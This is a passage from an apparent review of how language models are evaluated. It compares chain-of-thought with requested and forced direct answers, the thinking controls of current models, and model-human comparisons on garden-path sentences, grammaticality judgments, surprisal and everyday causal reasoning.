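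Each model answered every question in three conditions. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt included "Let's think step by step." In the requested condition, it asked for the final answer alone, without any working. The forced condition used the same prompt as the requested one, but the researchers also began the reply with `\boxed{`, so the model's next token fell inside the box where every prompt asked for the answer. The model could then add at most 16 tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, the reply also ended as soon as the model closed the box.

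To solve one MATH-500 problem, a model must find the number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When the researchers asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for the answer alone, it first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and took 84 tokens to arrive at 3/2. When they forced an answer, it used 12 tokens and wrongly gave the whole multiplication, 10 × 3/2. With chain-of-thought, it answered correctly in 218 tokens.

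Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's accuracy, so the researchers ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn templates with different wording and layout. They then calculated each model's gain by subtracting its accuracy with direct answers from its accuracy with chain-of-thought.

### Reasoning in requested answers

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it is longer than 16 tokens, the limit for most forced answers. On average, 43 per cent of requested answers were long on each of the two mathematics benchmarks, and 32 per cent were long on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, some models never gave a long answer and others always did.

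A long answer may only restate the question, so the researchers had a language model check a sample of 2,525 replies for steps towards the answer that the question did not supply. The model agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. At most 1 per cent of short answers contained such a step, compared with 63 per cent of long answers on GSM8K, 68 per cent on MATH-500 and 44 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. These figures imply that, when asked for a direct answer, the models reasoned in writing in more than a quarter of their mathematics answers and about a seventh of those on BIG-Bench Hard.

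Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt had no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it included "Do not show any working under any circumstances". Within individual models, accuracy on requested answers rose and fell with the share of long answers as the wording changed. Average accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 per cent under all six wordings the researchers tried.

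Uneven amounts of reasoning can distort a comparison between models, as the GSM8K results of two of the larger ones show:

| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with chain-of-thought | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Correct when asked for the answer alone | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Correct when forced | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Requested answers longer than 16 tokens | 41% | 0.3% |

Llama and Mistral appeared equally good at answering directly when asked to, but Llama often wrote at length and Mistral almost never did. Forcing a direct answer lowered Llama's score by 22 points and Mistral's by almost nothing. Whether direct answers are requested or forced also changes which model appears to benefit more from chain-of-thought. Mistral gains slightly more over requested answers (about 40 points to Llama's 39), but Llama gains far more over forced ones (61 points to Mistral's 41).

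Among the 29 smaller models, forcing a direct answer instead of asking for one changed which of two models gained more in 20 per cent of pairs on GSM8K, 21 per cent on MATH-500 and 18 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the prompt template reversed the order in just 4 to 8 per cent of pairs. Near-ties do not explain all the reversals. On MATH-500, the two models' gains differed by more than five points under both measures in 314 pairs, and 50 of those pairs changed order.

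Forcing direct answers instead of requesting them also changed some broader conclusions. An earlier study reported that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series when the gain was measured against requested answers, but in only four when it was measured against forced ones. Showing models five example problems with answers but no reasoning lowered average GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points when the researchers requested direct answers, but raised it by 2.9 points when they forced them. With requested answers, the examples cut the share of long answers from 44 to 4 per cent, so most of the apparent harm probably came from the loss of written reasoning.

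### Correcting for the hidden reasoning

Ariel and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the lengths of the requested answers. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If the long ones are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and the short ones as accurate as forced answers, then accuracy on requested answers is wC + (1 − w)F, and the gain over them is:

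C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

The gain over requested answers should therefore equal the gain over forced answers multiplied by 1 − w. On 398 MATH-500 problems, 79 per cent of Qwen4-Max's requested answers were long and its gain over forced answers was 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points over requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 3.9. An evaluator who had only the requested answers might conclude that written reasoning did little for the most accurate model in the study, even though most of those answers were already long.

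The assumptions behind the formula are only roughly true. On the MATH-500 questions that the 29 models answered at length, they were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent with chain-of-thought and 18 per cent when forced to answer directly. The correction still cut wrongly ordered pairs of models from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

On HotpotQA the correction failed, leaving 88 pairs in the wrong order compared with 84 without it. Many answers were longer than 16 tokens, but only a fifth of these contained a reasoning step. Chain-of-thought also raised scores by a median of only 0.7 points, so small disturbances were enough to change the order. The correction is therefore unsuitable for tests with long answers or tests where written reasoning hardly helps.

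### What forcing does to the answer

Forcing a direct answer can do more than remove reasoning. When asked for direct answers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long ones to only 4 per cent of MATH-500 questions, so forcing had little reasoning to remove. Yet the model got 36 per cent right when asked and 51 per cent when forced, so opening the box somehow improved its answers. Ariel and colleagues found that their main results held without this model, but they conclude that neither kind of direct answer isolates the effect of reasoning.

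Forcing a direct answer can also spoil its format. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, one of the larger models, scored 20 per cent on forced BIG-Bench Hard answers when scoring required the exact format, and 66 per cent when correct answers in other forms were accepted. The model might have written out an option's text without its letter. The strict score alone would have understated the model's ability because of a formatting problem.

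In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) began the replies of four models with "The answer is" and an open box, then let the models continue rather than cutting the replies short. Some replies had reasoning inside the box, an explanation after it or a second, revised answer, and some boxes stayed empty or never closed. Lei and colleagues scored only the first box. Compared with switching the thinking mode off, average accuracy fell from 84 to 75 per cent on yes-or-no questions, from 78 to 60 per cent on multiple-choice questions, and from 84 to 33 per cent on open-ended mathematics. Some of the last drop may come from malformed answers, so it may overstate the value of reasoning.

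### Thinking switches, closed thinking blocks and low effort

Many reasoning models have a switch that turns off their separate reasoning, which developers usually call thinking, but the model can still reason in its reply. With thinking turned off, most of the six models that Lei and colleagues tested gave a bare answer to 80 per cent or more of yes-or-no questions but to almost none of the open-ended ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9 per cent of its open-ended answers.

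Adding a strict instruction to answer without reasoning cut the share of replies with visible reasoning from 46 to 5 per cent on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, the share fell only from nearly 100 to 62 per cent, and accuracy dropped by about 15 points.

An evaluator can also fill in the thinking block, the part of the reply where a reasoning model writes before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a finished block containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model skipped its usual long search, with its false starts and checks, but still wrote a step-by-step solution before the final answer. It used between a fifth and a half as many tokens as usual. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, it was about as accurate as with full thinking. Reporting this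 as a direct answer would be a mistake, because the written solution is a shorter form of chain-of-thought.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, closed the thinking block in a similar way and then added "Answer:", so that the model had to give its answer next. DeepSeek-R1 solved 3.3 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, when forced to answer this way, compared with 76.7 per cent after reasoning. On a simpler task, counting letters in words, it scored 56 per cent directly and 99 per cent after reasoning. Dang and colleagues recognised that a forced answer can depend on the wording of the template and on random sampling, so they collected 64 answers to each question under several templates and treated them as a distribution. The same precaution would be useful when comparing models with people, whose answers to an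 item also vary.

The mildest restriction is to lower the effort setting, which shortens the reasoning but still allows it. Molinaro and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5 at the minimal setting. A tight token limit doesn't work as a substitute, because hidden reasoning counts toward the same limit. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model can reach the limit before producing any visible answer.

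### Which current models still allow a direct answer

Developers are withdrawing the controls that these methods rely on. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, lists which Claude models accept a request with thinking switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, lists which models accept the effort setting "none". The table also includes the settings that Lei and colleagues and Ariel and colleagues used for a Google model and an Alibaba model.

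| Model | Can the user switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes, before the answer, except at the two highest effort settings |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort settings |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
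| Gemini-3-Flash | No, the lowest setting is "minimal" |
| Qwen4-Max | Yes |

Researchers cannot guarantee a direct answer from Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that thinking is always on and that the interface returns an error if a user tries to write the beginning of the model's reply. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on the previous version, Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, and the default is high. Researchers can only lower the effort setting and ask for a direct answer.

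Reading answer probabilities is also becoming harder. OpenAI provides token probabilities for its GPT-6 models only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and GPT-6 Astra doesn't have that setting, so researchers cannot obtain them from that model.

Evaluators can still force an answer from other models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers controls every token of its reply. Ariel and colleagues could also write the start of a reply through Mistral's interface, a company that hosts DeepSeek's model, and Alibaba's interface to Qwen4-Max. They mention decision models, a newer alternative that scores a fixed set of options in a single pass and returns no text. These would suit many psychological tests, but the results would describe a specialised product rather than the chatbots people use.

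Studies that need direct answers will therefore have to rely mostly on open-weight models, older models and the smaller models in commercial families. Their findings about direct answers may not apply to the flagship models. In Ariel and colleagues' results, a model's size did not predict how often it reasoned when asked not to. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave more long answers on GSM8K than the 8-billion-parameter version, while the much larger Mistral model gave almost none.

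Even when a flagship model always has reasoning available, researchers can find out whether it reasoned before a given answer. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response. Anthropic returns a thinking block even when it hides the text, and returns none when the model skips thinking on a simple request. The length of the visible reply is not a reliable guide, since a one-word answer may follow thousands of hidden tokens. A researcher could keep only the answers that came without reasoning, but those would mostly be answers to questions the model treated as easy.

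### From benchmarks to psychological tests

Ariel and colleagues used benchmarks in mathematics, logic, language and question answering, and measured accuracy rather than how closely models match people. Applying their results to psychological tests is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some tests than for others. The potato and camera problem is an arithmetic word problem with an open answer, much like the questions in GSM8K, so models are likely to reason through it without being asked, as ChatGPT did. They are less likely to do so on a test that offers two short options.

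To isolate the effect of answer format, Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same mathematics questions in three formats, with thinking off. It gave a bare answer to 62.5 per cent of the yes-or-no versions, 10.5 per cent of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open-ended ones. Models also differ widely on a single format. On multiple-choice humanities questions with thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer 95.5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.7 per cent. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a two-option test is safe without checking the model they are using.

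Researchers comparing models with people have a further reason to check whether the models answered directly. Ariel and colleagues found that models were more likely to give long answers to harder questions. They rated a question's difficulty by the percentage of other models that got it wrong when forced to answer directly. On the two mathematics benchmarks, each 10-point increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by about 1.11, so the odds nearly double between a question that 20 per cent of the other models miss and one that 80 per cent miss. If the same happens on a psychological test, a model asked for direct answers will reason most often on the hardest items, which may be where people make the errors being studied. The model's errors would then come from a mixture of two ways of answering, and that mixture could cause a poor match with people.

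It takes little work to check how often a model gives long answers. On the mathematics benchmarks, the share of long answers in a sample of 50 questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the share in the full run. Where the model allows it, researchers can also force direct answers to the same questions and see whether their conclusion changes.

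## Understanding difficult sentences against the clock

Psychologists who study reading can control how long a person sees each word of a sentence and how long that person has to answer a question about it. Most comparisons between people and language models lack such a strict deadline, so limiting a model to direct answers is most likely to be fair in these experiments.

### Sentences that mislead and sentences that overload

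A garden-path sentence leads readers to a wrong interpretation partway through. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted. But the deer has to be the subject of "ran", so "hunted" has no object and what the man hunted is left unspecified. Many readers only partly correct themselves. They understand that the deer ran but still believe that the man hunted it. Reordering the sentence ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted") prevents the initial misreading.

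Double centre-embedded sentences are difficult because the reader has to remember three nouns until their verbs arrive in reverse order, not because the wording suggests a wrong interpretation. For example, "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" means that the man sat, the teacher called him and the student liked the teacher.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, examined why people fail on sentences like the one about the deer. People were less accurate when the word order was misleading, when the noun was a plausible object of the verb (a deer rather than a child for "hunted"), and when the verb normally takes an object. Plausibility had a larger effect than word order. People answered 95.4 per cent of simple questions correctly, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0 per cent of questions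 about the tempting misreading, such as whether the man hunted the deer. Both kinds of question had a five-second limit, and the accuracy on simple questions shows that this was enough time to read and answer an ordinary question.

The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78 per cent. According to a footnote, chain-of-thought prompting did not significantly change the results, but their next study shows that written reasoning can matter a great deal for such sentences.

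### Seven structures under one deadline

In October 2025, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant extended the comparison to 31 models and seven structures, four of them garden paths, in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. People saw each sentence one word at a time, with each word shown for 400 milliseconds and a 100-millisecond blank between words. A ten-word sentence took about five seconds, and nobody could look back at it. People then had five seconds to answer the question, and the researchers counted late answers as wrong. Each person saw only one test sentence, which prevented the learning through practice that occurred with the bat-and-ball problem.

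The models' prompts contained the whole sentence, the question, and a few solved examples of easier structures. For direct answers, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the right and wrong answers over eight prompts. They used only one prompt with thinking on because it was expensive to run. They could not turn thinking off in OpenAI's reasoning models, a problem that later models share, so they compared low effort with high effort instead. GPT-5 may therefore have done some reasoning before giving its low-effort answers. It also had a lower setting, "minimal", which Molinaro and colleagues used.

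The table gives an example of each structure and the share of correct answers. The study reports GPT-5's high-effort results as changes from low effort, so the last column adds those changes to the low-effort scores.

| Structure | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path: "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." | 13.3% | 32% | 87% |
| Garden path: "The complex houses married soldiers." | 18.5% | 45% | 81% |
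| Garden path: "The policeman saw the lights were off." | 29.7% | 45% | 92% |
| Garden path: "The chef hired last month worked overtime." | 41.7% | 65% | 94% |
| Several negatives: "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." | 28.0% | 83% | 82% |
| Double centre embedding: "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." | 32.3% | 98% | 98% |
| Similar nouns: "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain." | 36.9% | 100% | 99% |

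People averaged 28.3 per cent overall and 25.8 per cent on garden-path sentences. Most questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The low scores mean that people were misled by the sentences or ran out of time, and the scoring does not distinguish between the two.

### How the effort setting changes the conclusion

The study's abstract says that the strongest models are nearly perfect on the other structures but struggle on garden paths, and it cites GPT-5's scores of 93.7 and 46.8 per cent. Those are the low-effort scores. At high effort, the average for garden paths is:

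(87 + 81 + 92 + 94) / 4 = 88.5 per cent

GPT-5's average on the other three structures barely changes, from 93.7 to 93.0 per cent, while the gap between the two groups shrinks from 47 points to less than 5. Its overall accuracy rises from 65.6 to 88.9 per cent. An abstract based on the high-effort run would have reported that GPT-5 understands garden-path sentences almost as well as the other structures.

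Another of the study's main findings, that models resemble people most on garden paths, also depends on the effort setting for GPT-5. At low effort, the model scored 21 points above people on garden paths and 61 points above them on the other structures. At high effort, it scored about 63 points above them on garden paths and still 61 on the others, so it no longer resembled people more on garden paths.

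GPT-5 improves the most, however. On the same calculation, o3's garden-path score rises from 66.5 to about 79 per cent, and o4-mini's only from 54.5 to about 56. The abstract's contrast between garden paths and other structures therefore holds for o4-mini at either setting. Using one prompt instead of eight cannot explain GPT-5's gains on the garden paths, which ranged from 29 to 55 points, because a score near 90 per cent on about 40 sentences per structure has a standard error of about five points. The same change could easily explain o4-mini's changes of two or three points on garden paths.

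Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that models do well on the other structures because those mainly tax working memory, and models have more of it than people do, while garden paths require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. A study of models' internal activity suggests why discarding it might be hard when a model answers directly. A transformer computes its internal states for "the deer" when it reads those words and does not revise them when it reads "ran". In 24 open-weight models, Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found that the abandoned interpretation affected how the models continued later, unrelated sentences. After the sentence about the deer, the models were more likely to treat the baby as the object in "While the nurse washed the baby". The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

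Ding replaced the internal states of "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted". This removed nearly two thirds of the effect on average, and almost all of it in the two largest models tested this way. Written reasoning could help by letting a model restate the sentence and answer from the restatement. Ding did not test this, and found that models asked about a sentence were no more likely to misread it if it had a larger effect on later text. The link to GPT-5's improvement is therefore speculative.

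Scores on the easy versions of the sentences raise a further doubt about what the garden-path scores measure. On "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which contains no false start, GPT-5 at low effort scored 27 per cent, against 32 on the garden path. People scored 19.1 per cent, against 13.3 on the garden path. The wrong answers apparently came from inferring that a man hunting near a deer was hunting the deer. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge in their first paper that the accurate answer to whether he was is "not necessarily", but they score "yes" as wrong. Across the easy versions of all four garden paths, GPT-5 scored 64.5 per cent, so the misleading structure can account for only 18 points of its shortfall at low effort. Part of its improvement at high effort probably came from applying a stricter standard for what a sentence implies.

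### More accurate and sometimes more human

The study's other results show that researchers interested in human fit cannot simply switch reasoning off, because it does more than make models less human-like. For example, it lowered average accuracy by 26 points for the smallest Qwen model, 18 for the smallest DeepSeek model and 11 for the next-smallest DeepSeek model.

The smallest Qwen model averaged 22 per cent, closer to the human 28.3 per cent than its 48 per cent without thinking. But its pattern of answers was nothing like people's. It scored 8 per cent on garden paths and 92 per cent on the sentences with several negatives. In the study's printed examples, the right answer is "no" for garden paths and "yes" for the sentences with several negatives, so a model that said "yes" to almost everything would score this way.

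Amouyal and colleagues also ranked the seven structures by average accuracy for people and for each model, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical. o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest correlation, 0.93. This matches the value calculated from its low-effort scores, while its high-effort scores give about 0.85. GPT-5's correlation instead rose from about 0.68 at low effort to 0.79 at high effort, even though its accuracy moved much further from people's. Qwen-32B, the open-weight model with the best match, rose from about 0.79 with thinking off to 0.86 with it on. These changes are small given that there are only seven structures, two of which differ by less than two points in people's accuracy, and they don't support the idea that direct answers always reproduce the human order better.

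In the third comparison, a model resembles people if it does better on the easy version of a sentence than on the hard one. To show this gap, a model had to be capable enough to understand the easy version but not so capable that it also mastered the hard one. Thinking produced the gap in some cases and removed it in others. Qwen-8B and Qwen-14B showed it on sentences like the one about the deer only with thinking on. But thinking removed the gap on double centre embedding for Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B, on similar nouns for Qwen-4B and Qwen-8B, and on sentences like the one about the chef for o3. Some of these changes may be noise, because the measure counts a one-point difference the same as a forty-point one. Comparing accuracy can also miss a resemblance in effort. DeepSeek-R1, for example, writes longer reasoning about garden-path sentences than about plain ones.

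The people in both studies all worked under time pressure, so the low-effort scores are the fairer comparison. Nobody knows how GPT-5 at high effort compares with people who can see the sentence and have time to reread it. Without that comparison, its score of 88.5 per cent shows what the model can do but is little evidence of whether it reads as people do.

### Judging grammar by answers and by probabilities

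The required response format can change a study's conclusion even when no one varies the model's reasoning. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT whether 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, were grammatically correct. Each model judged each sentence ten times. The models were right 57.2 per cent of the time and answered "yes" 74.7 per cent of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and they often changed their answers when a sentence was repeated.

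The 80 people who judged the same sentences scored well above chance on both kinds and were more consistent than the models. Dentella and colleagues mention no time limit, but the median participant finished all 110 items in just over nine minutes, or about five seconds each. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, disputed this, arguing that the question also tests whether a model understands the phrase "grammatically correct". For each sentence, they wrote a second version that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which of the two a model assigned a higher probability. This was the grammatical one nearly every time, except for centre-embedded sentences, which people judged correctly only 47.1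 per cent of the time. The differences in probability also predicted which sentences people accepted, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had replied freely and the researchers had then classified the replies. Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instruction as the people, to respond with C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people, though the two GPT-3 models stayed near chance.

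Part of this reversal comes from testing a newer model, GPT-4, which was not in the original study. The results for the older GPT-3-davinci-003 are more informative because both teams tested it. It said "yes" 89 per cent of the time when it could reply freely. When it had to choose a letter, it lost that bias but stayed near chance. It was close to perfect when the researchers compared probabilities. The probabilities showed that the model could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, a competence (in the first section's sense) that its answers hid.

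Dentella's team replied in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. They have a point about the probability test, because people judged each sentence without seeing its partner, whereas the test needs only a preference between the two versions. The C-or-N test avoids this problem because people and models faced the same choice.

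Later work has also questioned whether probability measures grammar. A grammatical sentence can be improbable because its words are rare or its meaning is odd. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compared one kind of grammatical violation with one kind of semantic violation and one kind of pragmatic violation. Its results count against using probability as a general test of grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity, and the classifier distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probabilities did. This suggests that even Hu and colleagues' method may understate what a model has learned.

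Asking a model to choose between two sentences introduces a different error, because some models favour an option for its position. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents every pair in both orders and reports how often the model's choice stays the same. The prompt's wording can also affect the result, as Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu found when GPT-4o could match either naive or expert judgments of grammaticality, depending on how the task was framed.

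### Surprise as a measure of reading difficulty

Researchers can avoid questions altogether by measuring how unexpected each word is to a model and comparing that with how long people take to read it. The measure is called surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Surprisal theory holds that a word's difficulty for a reader is proportional to its surprisal. If that were true of garden-path sentences, a single forward pass per word would be enough to predict human difficulty, without any written reasoning.

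The theory works well for ordinary text but not for garden paths. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) discusses sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which someone fed the lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity. Without "who was", people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the two words after it, and the surprisal of these three words for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is about 4 bits higher. In ordinary text, each extra bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted delay is 4 × 2 = 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

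One possible explanation is that a model keeps more interpretations open than a person can. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit grammatical analyses as they read, and limited the number of analyses to between one and 1,000. Tighter limits generally made the predicted delay longer, though a limit of one produced analyses too poor to help. Even when the researchers kept only the analyses with the wrong interpretation, the predicted delay was still far too short.

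A larger study suggests that surprisal misses most of the delay when readers go back to reread. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers moved straight on from the word that resolved the ambiguity, they spent 17 milliseconds longer on it than in the unambiguous version, close to GPT-2's prediction of 12 milliseconds. When they went back instead, the ambiguity added 584 milliseconds to the time they spent at the next word before moving on, including rereading, but the best prediction was 29 milliseconds. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted even smaller effects.

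A different formula for converting surprisal into time would not solve the problem. Timkey, Huang and colleagues compared words with the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits, in ordinary and garden-path sentences. Readers who went back spent about 800 milliseconds before moving on in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 in garden paths. No rule that assigns one reading time to each level of surprisal can produce both figures. The researchers think the extra time goes into repairing the interpretation of the sentence, a separate process from predicting the next word. This is not fully settled, since Ding cites work by Yoshida and colleagues (2026) in which suitably trained models closed the gap between surprisal and reading times.

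These readers saw the whole sentence on the screen, whereas Amouyal and colleagues' participants saw each word for 400 milliseconds and could not go back. Those participants could not do the rereading that surprisal fails to predict, though they could still go over the sentence in memory. A direct answer is therefore a closer match for them than for people reading at their own pace, who often return to the beginning of a garden-path sentence.

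## Everyday causal judgments: accuracy against human fit

With more reasoning, GPT-5 read garden-path sentences more accurately but less like a person. Studdiford and Lupyan found that accuracy and human fit similarly diverged on a simpler task, judging the causes and outcomes of everyday events. Most of their models answered directly, so the researchers could examine the internals of some of them for the source of the human-like mistakes.

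### Soup on the stove and soup on the table

In one item, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People found this trivial. When the soup was on the table, the correct option was "colder", but most people still chose "warmer". They did much better at inferring the cause. When told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they could usually work out that the soup was on the table.

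Some of the 433 items are about changes in an object's state or position, and others are about directions. A painting north of Ali is still north after Ali turns around, but people were right only half the time on compass questions about nearby objects, and 61 per cent of the time on those about cities and other distant places. The 142 participants each answered 55 items at their own pace, so about 18 people answered each item.

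People answered 71 per cent of the test items correctly on average. Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, had the best human fit but answered only 61 per cent correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent, but both matched people's pattern of right and wrong answers less well.

Gemma 4 12B gave the best fit. Its scores, combined with the category of each item and whether it asked for a cause or an outcome, explained 49 per cent of the variation in human accuracy between items. No model could have explained all of it, because with only 18 people per item, roughly a fifth of the variation is sampling error.

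### Whether the most accurate models reasoned first

Studdiford and Lupyan list DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 as chain-of-thought models, so written reasoning could explain both the higher accuracy and the poorer fit. DeepSeek's developer documentation confirms that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned, and Studdiford and Lupyan set no limit on the length of its reasoning.

GPT-5.2 probably answered without reasoning, though Studdiford and Lupyan do not report its reasoning effort setting. They ran the commercial models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model write the most probable token every time. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", the default. It could still have reasoned in its visible reply, but then the correct option would seldom have appeared within the first five tokens, as the scoring required.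 If GPT-5.2 did not reason, it reached 87 per cent with direct answers.

In that case, the study cannot show that reasoning makes a model less human-like. GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 12B both answered without written reasoning, yet GPT-5.2, the stronger model, fitted people's judgments less well. For researchers who exclude written reasoning to make a model resemble people, the choice of model may therefore matter as much.

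The scoring also puts very accurate models at a disadvantage, because they make few errors to compare with people's. If human accuracy followed a bell curve across items, the right-or-wrong scores of a model that misses 10 per cent of the items could explain at most about 34 per cent of the variation in human accuracy, even if the model failed on exactly the items that people found hardest. For a model that misses 39 per cent, the limit is about 62 per cent. Some of the weaker fit of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 may therefore be due to the scoring.

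DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained information about people that its answers did not. The model wrote more on items that people often got wrong. Human accuracy fell by about two percentage points with each doubling in the length of the reasoning, after controlling for the type of item and the direct answers of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Studdiford and Lupyan describe length as a better predictor than the model outputs, but in their regression Gemma's direct answers were the stronger predictor (t = 7.0, compared with 3.3 for length). Each improved the prediction when the other was included, so a study that leaves out written reasoning loses some evidence about which items people find hard.

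### Inside the model at the moment of answering

Because each direct answer came from a single forward pass, Studdiford and Lupyan could test which parts of a scenario each attention head (which they also call a neuron) responds to. They recorded the logit difference between the right and wrong options for an item. Then they ran the model on a slightly altered version of the item, copied one head's activity from that run into the run on the original item, and measured how much the logit difference changed.

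Some alterations changed the content of the scenario without affecting the answer, such as replacing the soup with porridge. Others changed its structure and reversed the answer, such as moving the soup from the table to the stove. For the heads with the most influence on Gemma 2 27B's answers, the changes in content had the larger effect in all 11 categories of item, although a head that tracks what causes what should matter mainly when the structure changes. The comparison may be slightly unequal, because a change in content often replaces a noun in two places ("the painting" becomes "the statue"), whereas a structural change can be a single word.

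A larger analysis covered 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan disabled the heads most sensitive to content, the heads most sensitive to structure, or a random set of heads, and compared the model's answers with people's again. They also tested Gemma 4 12B on 96 new items, made from six scenarios with 16 nouns each. Changing the noun never changed the correct answer, but it had a large effect on how the 175 people who took this second test answered. When food was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, people did fairly well if the food was stew, were close to chance if it was rice, and were mostly wrong if it was broth.

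The table compares the effect of disabling the content-sensitive heads with that of disabling random ones. A positive change in the logit difference means the model shifted towards the right answer.

| | Change in correlation with people | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, main items | −0.21 | +0.65 |
| 15 models, main items | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 4 12B, items differing by one noun | −0.61 | +3.40 |

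Disabling the content-sensitive heads made Gemma 4 12B more accurate but less like people. On the items that differed by one noun, the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one rose by 3.40, which multiplies the odds by about 30. In all of these items the familiar outcome does not happen (as when Ali bumps a lamp and the glass does not break), so the heads may have been biasing the model towards what usually happens to such objects. The gain is not general, since accuracy fell slightly across the 15 models, but the loss of human fit is more consistent. On the main items, disabling the structure-sensitive heads affected fit almost the same as disabling random ones, though it did more damage on the items that differed by one noun.

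In another analysis, which is weaker evidence, Studdiford and Lupyan used the activity of 11 influential heads in Gemma 2 27B to predict which items people would get right. The heads improved the prediction even after controlling for the model's own answers and how common the wording was. But these heads did not predict human accuracy significantly better than heads chosen at random from the same model. Information about which items people find difficult seems to be spread widely through the model, so predicting human accuracy from a particular set of heads does not show that those heads have a special connection to human reasoning.

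### From the model's heads to human reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning in people and models is "more consistent with a form of pattern-matching than with abstract world models". Such a world model represents how the things in a scene affect one another, so it should give the same answer for soup and broth. But people's answers depended on the noun, as the models' did, and the heads that responded to the noun accounted for much of the models' resemblance to people. Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people probably reason from content in a similar way.

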